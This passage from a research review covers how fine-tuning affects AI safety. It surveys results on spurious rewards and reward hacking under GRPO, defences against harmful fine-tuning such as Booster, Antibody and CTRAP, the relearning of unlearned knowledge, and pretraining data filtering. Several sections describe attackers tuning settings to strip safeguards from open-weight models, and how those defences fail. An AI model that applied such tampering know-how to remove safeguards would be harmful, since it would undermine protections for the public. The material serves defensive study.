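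Reinforcement learning differs from imitation in two ways, because it trains the model on its own answers and also pushes it away from bad ones. The team tested these differences separately on the chemistry questions. Training the model only on its own correct answers gave results like reinforcement learning, while training it on both good and bad answers from outside sources gave results like imitation. The benefit therefore came from using the model's own answers.

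Forgetting closely followed how far the model's predictions on the new task had moved from the original ones, as measured by KL divergence. This distance explained 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting in a small image classifier and 71 per cent in the language models. The size of the change in the weights explained only 34 to 58 per cent in the image classifier, depending on the measure.

Part of the team's theory shows why the starting probability matters. Suppose the model already succeeds with probability $s$. The closest policy that always succeeds keeps the successful answers in their current proportions and drops the rest. Its distance from the original model is

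$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{new}}\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{original}}) = -\log s$$

A model that succeeds with probability $s$ has to move by $-\ln s$ nats, which is also the supervised loss on an event of that probability. This is 0.69 nats for a model that succeeds half the time and 4.6 for one that succeeds 1 per cent of the time. The team proved that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the closest successful policy available to the model. Imitation can lead to a much more distant one, depending on whose answers the model copies.

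Reinforcement learning is not the only way to reduce forgetting, however. For the image classifier, the team could calculate the set of correct labels closest to the model's existing predictions, and training the model to imitate those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. This is good evidence that a model changes less when the training data are close to what it already predicts. But the models in these experiments still learned the new task well, so training on their own answers protected their other abilities without preventing them from learning the rewarded behaviour.

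### Habits that grow under random rewards

A second test went against the simple argument. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on mathematics problems, but assigned the rewards at random. The model's score on MATH-500, a standard test, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards depended on the right answer. The rise was unexpected because random rewards favour no kind of answer, so the average update should be zero.

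The model wrote out its reasoning as computer code, without running the code, 65 per cent of the time before training and more than 90 per cent afterwards. This model's answers tend to be better when it writes code, so the conference summary of *Spurious Rewards* concludes that making it write code more often can raise its score without teaching it any new reasoning skill.

Shao and colleagues trace the effect to a rule called clipping, which limits how far one batch of answers can change the model. For each token, GRPO uses the smaller of two quantities:

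$$\min\big(r A,\; \mathrm{clip}(r,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big), \qquad r = \frac{\pi_{\text{current}}}{\pi_{\text{old}}}$$

The ratio $r$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. The token stops receiving updates once $r$ exceeds $1+\epsilon$ if the advantage is positive, or once $r$ falls below $1-\epsilon$ if the advantage is negative.

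If $\epsilon = 0.2$ and a token has an initial probability of 0.9, the upper limit is 1.08, which no probability can reach, so clipping never blocks an increase. The lower limit is 0.72, so clipping can block a decrease. For a token with an initial probability of 0.02, the limits are 0.024 and 0.016, and training can easily reach both. Random rewards push probabilities up and down equally, but for tokens that were already likely, clipping blocks more of the downward pushes than the upward ones. The common behaviour therefore becomes more common, although it is rewarded no more than any other.

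Random rewards often failed to improve other models, including Llama 3 and OLMo 2, and later papers disagree about why they helped Qwen. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes gains like Qwen's to contamination, meaning that test questions had appeared in the model's earlier training data. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also argues that the training activates memorised shortcuts, and tries to locate the layers responsible. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports experiments on data presumed absent from the model's earlier training. It finds that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are, and does not extract useful information from the rewards.

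These objections mostly concern the rise in test scores. Memorised answers could explain why Qwen got more questions right, but they don't so easily explain why it wrote code more often. The increase in code is the result that matters for the gradient argument, because it shows a habit growing even though the reward didn't favour it. The argument still holds for a habit that occurs every time, since its probability can't rise further. But a request to cheat usually makes cheating common, not universal. Under GRPO, clipping could then strengthen the cheating even on exercises where it earns no more reward than an honest answer.

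## Protection when someone else chooses the training data

Training-time aids work only if whoever runs the training uses them. Researchers have mostly assumed this in experiments so far, because they both wanted the protection and ran the training. Elsewhere, the person who wants the protection may not be the one running the training.

| Situation | Who chooses the data | Who runs the training | Can the model's developer insist on an aid? |
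|---|---|---|---|
| A developer trains on its own flawed data | The developer | The developer | Yes |
| A company fine-tunes its model on customers' data | The customer | The company | Yes |
| A developer publishes the model's weights | Anyone | Anyone | No |

A developer training on its own flawed data is in the best position, because nobody is trying to defeat the aid and, if it fails, the developer can inspect the data, change the aid and train again.

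A fine-tuning service is harder to protect because the customer supplies the training examples, some of which may be harmful, by accident or on purpose. But the company trains and hosts the model, and the customer never handles the weights, so the company can attach any aid it likes during training. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can train the model on anything and leave the aid out.

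*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) sorts defences by whether they act before release, during fine-tuning or afterwards. A developer who makes the weights public can rely only on defences that act before release, which excludes prompts, steering vectors and removable adapters because they all act during fine-tuning.

### What a fine-tuning service would need

The company has to choose its aid before it knows what a customer will upload. Zhou and colleagues needed only 100 harmful questions and answers to train their security vector, and public datasets contain many more. Kinds of harm the company hasn't thought of are harder to prepare for. Hossain and colleagues mention data that pass a provider's moderation filters and still teach harmful behaviour. An adapter that makes openly harmful answers predictable may not make disguised ones any more predictable.

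An adapter suits this job better than a prompt because inoculation prompts can leave hidden triggers, and a customer who wants a harmful model will look for them. The company can also limit the learning rate, since security vectors protect less at higher rates.

Since the company can't tell in advance which customers are honest, all of them would have to train with the aid. The drawback may be small for many, as it was with Zhou and colleagues' invented profiles, but inoculation adapters can weaken a wanted trait that appears in the same answers as the unwanted one. The aid would probably do the most harm to customers with a legitimate reason to train on something close to the blocked behaviour, such as a firm that wants a model to write realistic examples of abuse for training its moderators.

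Zhou and colleagues tested ordinary harmful examples but left out an important case, data from a customer who knew about the adapter and tried to get round it. A customer could also train the same model again. The company would have to attach the aid every time, because Grant and colleagues found no sign that one protected run makes a model resistant to the next.

### Small gradients without the behaviour

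A company wouldn't need to attach anything if the model itself were slow to learn from harmful data. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) tried to build such a model in *Booster*. They used two datasets, one pairing harmful questions with refusals and the other pairing harmful questions with harmful answers. If $f(w)$ is the loss on the refusals and $h(w)$ the loss on the harmful answers, the objective is

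$$\min_w\; f(w) + \lambda\left[h(w) - h\!\left(w - \alpha\frac{\nabla h(w)}{\lVert\nabla h(w)\rVert}\right)\right]$$

The first term trains the model to refuse. The bracketed term measures how much the harmful loss would fall after one step of training on harmful answers, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily to penalise that fall. For a small step size $\alpha$, the bracketed term is close to $\alpha\lVert\nabla h(w)\rVert$, so the penalty is roughly proportional to the length of the gradient of the harmful loss.

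Each training step requires three gradients. The first is the gradient of the refusal loss, and the second is the gradient of the harmful loss. The method then takes a trial step towards the harmful answers and calculates the harmful gradient again from there. The actual update combines all three, leaving out a term with second derivatives that would be expensive to compute:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\Big[\nabla f(w) + \lambda\big(\nabla h(w) - \nabla h(w_{\text{trial}})\big)\Big]$$

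The team then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B as a customer might, using 1,000 examples of which 10 per cent were harmful. The rest trained it to classify sentences as positive or negative. A classifier judged 33.7 per cent of an ordinary model's answers to harmful instructions to be harmful, compared with 8.3 per cent for a model prepared with Booster. Both models classified about 93 per cent of the sentences correctly. The provider needed few harmful examples in advance. With 50, about 5 per cent of answers were judged harmful, but with 20 the figure was 54 per cent.

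The protection weakened as the amount of harmful training grew. With 20 per cent harmful examples, the prepared model's score rose to 25.5 per cent. With 2,500 examples, 10 per cent of them harmful, it reached 50.9 per cent, compared with 75.3 per cent for the ordinary model.

#### Antibody

In *Antibody*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) start from a similar idea. They want the harmful loss to be flat around the model's weights, meaning that no small change to the weights lowers it much:

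$$L_{\text{sharp}}(\theta) = L_{\text{harm}}(\theta) - \min_{\lVert\phi-\theta\rVert\le\rho} L_{\text{harm}}(\phi)$$

Here $\rho$ is the largest change they consider. They estimate the minimum with a single gradient step, which turns this into Booster's penalty. Unlike Booster, Antibody adjusts the penalty's strength at every step and applies it only when training on refusals doesn't already flatten the harmful loss enough. A second penalty in the preparation trains the model to keep refusing after a simulated harmful step.

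The team warns that even small harmful gradients can accumulate over many updates, as they did in the one-weight model of an aid. So Antibody also acts during the customer's fine-tuning, by giving each example its own weight in the loss. For a question $x_i$ with answer $y_i$, it compares the probability of that answer with the probability of a standard refusal, $y_{\text{ref}}$:

$$r_i = \log\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x_i)}{\pi(y_{\text{ref}}\mid x_i)}, \qquad \text{weight}_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\tau}}$$

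The sum covers the examples in the same batch, and the team set $\tau$ to 1. An example therefore gets about 150 times less weight than one whose $r$ is 5 higher. The rule favours examples whose answers the model already assigns a higher probability than a refusal, whereas in ordinary training the examples a model predicts worst have the most influence.

The table shows results for Llama-2-7B when 20 per cent of the customer's examples were harmful. Each cell gives the percentage of harmful answers, followed by the score on the customer's task.

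| Customer's task | No defence | Booster | Antibody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative sentences | 36.3 / 92.7 | 14.3 / 92.6 | 1.5 / 93.6 |
| Sorting news articles | 34.6 / 85.4 | 15.9 / 86.7 | 1.2 / 87.3 |
| School mathematics | 23.9 / 10.9 | 9.1 / 16.3 | 1.2 / 15.1 |
| Following general instructions | 39.5 / 61.4 | 36.9 / 65.2 | 24.2 / 58.1 |

Antibody worked very well on the three narrow tasks. But in a single run on general instructions, which are probably closest to what many customers want, nearly a quarter of the answers were still harmful and the task score fell.

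Flattening the loss lowered the harmful score on the mathematics task from 23.9 to 13.0 per cent, slightly less than half of the total improvement. Weighting the examples then lowered it to 4.4 per cent, and adding the second penalty lowered it to 1.2 per cent. Nguyen and colleagues confirmed that the harmful examples had smaller gradients than the honest ones at the start of fine-tuning. Small initial gradients were therefore not enough to keep the model safe for the whole run.

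Preparing the model took 5.8 hours instead of 1, but the company has to do this only once. The weighting added about 12 minutes to a fine-tuning job that would otherwise take about 15, and it would slow every customer's job. Antibody also began to fail at ten times the usual learning rate.

### A flat loss and a matched target

Antibody and a removable adapter both make the gradients from harmful data small, but in different ways. In the gradient formula $J^\top(p-y)$, the adapter shrinks the error, $p-y$, by making the model predict the harmful answer. Antibody relies on a flat loss, where the error can stay large if small changes to the weights do little to correct it.

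The one-weight model can illustrate both. If changing the weight by 1 changes the score for the behaviour by $s$, the size of the gradient is $s(1-p)$.

| | Probability of the behaviour during training | Error | $s$ | Gradient size | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched target (with an aid) | 0.953 | 0.047 | 1 | 0.047 | 0.05 |
| Flat loss (no aid) | 0.047 | 0.953 | 0.05 | 0.048 | 3.05 |

The gradients are almost the same, but the losses are very different. With the matched target, the model shows the behaviour throughout training and has little left to learn, while with the flat loss it rarely shows the behaviour and still has nearly all of it to learn. The flat loss's protection depends on $s$ staying small. In a real network, $s$ changes as the weights change, including when the model trains on the customer's honest examples. If $s$ grows, the large remaining error can drive learning.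 A higher learning rate can also make up for a small $s$.

Booster fits neither row neatly. Huang and colleagues found that their prepared model started with a *lower* loss on harmful answers than an ordinary safety-trained model, and that this loss then fell more slowly. Some of Booster's protection may therefore come from smaller errors. A model can predict most of the words in a harmful answer well and still refuse, because refusal depends largely on the first few words of its reply.

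The optimiser also affects how well a flat loss protects a model. Adam enlarges small gradients unless other examples supply larger ones, so a flat loss should protect better when harmful examples are mixed with honest ones. Results in *CTRAP* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) fit this prediction. After training on 500 purely harmful examples, Gemma-2-9B was about as harmful with Booster as without it. When 25 per cent of the examples were harmful, Booster reduced harmful answers by about a third. But the purely harmful dataset also contained more harmful examples, which alone could explain the difference.

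### Making harmful training damage the model

Yi and colleagues' own method, CTRAP, prepares the model so that learning harmful behaviour destroys its general abilities, which leaves an attacker with a useless model. It isn't designed to prevent the learning itself.

The preparation uses a "collapse loss", which is low when the model predicts one fixed token, such as "error", whatever the text before it. The full objective is

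$$\min_\theta\; L_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda\, L_{\text{collapse}}\big(\theta - \alpha\nabla L_{\text{harm}}(\theta)\big)$$

At each step, the method finds the direction in which harmful training would move the weights, takes a trial step in that direction, and measures the collapse loss on ordinary conversations. Minimising the whole objective produces a model that behaves normally at its current weights but starts repeating "error" if someone trains it on harmful answers. Antibody's second penalty uses a similar trial step, but trains the model to refuse after that step instead of collapsing.

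After training on 500 harmful examples, Gemma-2-9B gave harmful answers 11.3 per cent of the time with the defence and 65.5 per cent without it. One protected model began its reply to a harmful question with "There are no" and then repeated "error" until it stopped. For honest customers, average accuracy across three models was 0.7 points higher with the defence on judging sentences, 0.7 points lower on sorting news and unchanged on mathematics. The largest loss was 3 points, for Qwen2-7B on mathematics.

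With this method, a customer whose dataset accidentally contains harmful examples may get back a model that is worse at everything. The collapse depends on real training moving the weights in roughly the direction the trial steps simulated. The main experiments all used the same learning rate, so they don't show what would happen if an attacker varied it.

### When anyone can change the weights

Hossain and colleagues gave attackers that freedom. They tested 21 open models against nine kinds of tampering, most of them forms of fine-tuning, and tried 40 settings for each combination of model and attack. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90 per cent of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

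Every model lost its safeguards to at least one attack, including five versions of Llama-3-8B trained to resist tampering. Each model's worst result was above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 of how fully it complied with harmful requests. The team concludes that current defences built in before release largely fail when attackers can search for effective attack settings.

This helps explain why published results often look better. Hossain and colleagues cite a review's observation that papers on such defences often report resistance to thousands of fine-tuning steps, while the best defences last only several hundred when other researchers attack them. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) adds that a single score can hide that a defence strengthens one aspect of safety but leaves another exposed. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) proved in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that no test of a model's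 answers before an update can guarantee its behaviour afterwards.

### Abilities that return quickly

If nobody attaches an aid, a model's existing ability to misbehave can make it learn to misbehave faster. A model that can already do something when asked often needs only a few examples to start doing it by default, because it already has most of the necessary skill and knowledge. The gradient argument doesn't rule this out, because a safety-trained model still makes large prediction errors on harmful answers under ordinary prompts.

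Unlearning, which is meant to remove knowledge from a trained model, can quickly stop protecting it under further training. Yi and colleagues applied two unlearning defences to Llama-2-7B, then fine-tuned it on harmful examples. The defences worked at first, but after about 400 steps the models were roughly as harmful as an undefended one.

An attacker who restores forgotten knowledge by fine-tuning could simply be teaching it to the model again. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) tests this by fine-tuning unlearned models on 10 or 30 per cent of the facts they were supposed to have forgotten, then asking about the others. The models recovered many of the others too, and since these weren't in the new training data, they must still have been in the weights. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), training on forgotten biology also brought back forgotten knowledge of computer security.

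Even training on harmless data can restore forgotten material. *BLUR* (2025) reports that this effect is stronger when the new data overlap more with that material. According to *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), a model retrained from the start without the material should not recover it in this way. One explanation is that unlearning mostly adds a general tendency not to answer. The same weights would then affect many forgotten facts at once, so training on one fact would also restore the others.

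#### A pull back towards pretraining

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose a broader explanation in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. They argue that fine-tuned models are "elastic", meaning that they tend to return to the behaviour they learned in pretraining, the initial training on a huge collection of text. Their theory treats a language model as a way of compressing its training data. When further training disturbs the model, the change in its fit to each earlier dataset is inversely proportional to the dataset's size:

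$$|\mathcal{D}_i|\;\Delta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathcal{P}_\theta\,\Vert\,\mathcal{P}_{\mathcal{D}_i}\big) \approx \text{constant}$$

Here $|\mathcal{D}_i|$ is the size of dataset $i$, and $\Delta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the change in the KL divergence between the model's predictions and that dataset. There is far more pretraining data than safety data, so a small disturbance should damage safe behaviour far more than anything learned in pretraining. The result relies on an assumption about how the data are distributed, which the team lists as the theory's main limitation.

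In one experiment, the team saved copies of a model at three points during fine-tuning, then trained later copies on answers from earlier ones and earlier copies on answers from later ones. In all 27 comparisons, the training loss was lower when later copies were trained on earlier copies' answers, though sometimes by as little as 0.0002. The two directions used different text, and the earlier copies' answers may have been easier to predict, which weakens this evidence.

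In a second, more convincing experiment, the team trained Gemma-2B and Llama-2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe answers started out safer but lost safety faster, and could end up less safe than models trained on fewer. The initial drop in safety was also faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

Large errors alone can't explain why the safer models were overtaken. In the one-weight model, whichever copy starts safer stays safer while both train on the same data. Elasticity is one possible explanation. Another is that longer safety training leaves the weights where harmful gradients are larger, which would be the opposite of what Booster and Antibody try to achieve.

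### Leaving the knowledge out

A developer who plans to publish a model's weights can instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on text from which they had removed material related to biological weapons. They used a list of keywords to flag suspicious documents. In the stricter version, they removed everything flagged, about 8 per cent of the pretraining documents. In the other version, a classifier checked the flagged documents in the last stage of training and kept the harmless ones. The filtering didn't noticeably reduce the models' general abilities.

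The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models with existing safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles didn't restore the knowledge either, but it quickly undid the other safeguards.

A model whose training data was filtered predicts the missing material badly, so it makes large errors when someone trains it on that material. The protection comes from how much the model has to learn, not from small errors. Each example teaches it a few facts, and it has no hidden knowledge for the training to bring out, so it learns slowly.

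Filtering also lasts longer than unlearning in smaller models. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) compares the amount of medical text that models with 1.8 billion parameters needed to match an unfiltered model. A model trained with individual medical tokens removed needed 13 times as much as one that had unlearned medicine, while a model trained with whole documents removed needed only 1.5 times as much.

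In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed medical documents from the pretraining data. After every 50 steps of ordinary training, they also took one step that *raised* the model's loss on some of the removed documents. The table shows how many tokens of medical papers the models then had to train on to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model.

| Method | 113 million parameters | 1.03 billion parameters |
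|---|---|---|
| Removing documents | 0.13 million | 0.10 million |
| Removing tokens | 0.16 million | 0.23 million |
| Removing documents, then unlearning after pretraining | 0.17 million | 0.15 million |
| Removing documents and raising the loss during pretraining | 0.39 million | 2.09 million |

In the larger model, raising the loss during pretraining increased the amount of text needed about twentyfold. The model started with larger errors on medical text than one trained on filtered data alone, but took longer to correct them.

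Two million tokens is still very little text, far less than the 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*, but the tests aren't directly comparable. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical papers, which probably improves as soon as the model picks up their style. O'Brien and colleagues asked about particular facts. O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not a large obstacle for someone who can already fine-tune a model. They think the shortage of good data may be a bigger obstacle, since the dataset and test questions they used cost over $200,000 to make.

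A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in its prompt. Adding another safeguard reduced this problem, but every combination that O'Brien and colleagues tried failed when the model was fine-tuned and then asked questions with the relevant text supplied.

Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for traits. Models trained without toxic text are not consistently harder to fine-tune into harmful behaviour, and are sometimes easier to trick with prompts. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because rudeness or willingness to help with a crime doesn't depend on precise facts from a few documents. If they are right, developers can't use filtering to protect a public model from learning most of the traits that inoculation prompting and preventative steering aim to block.
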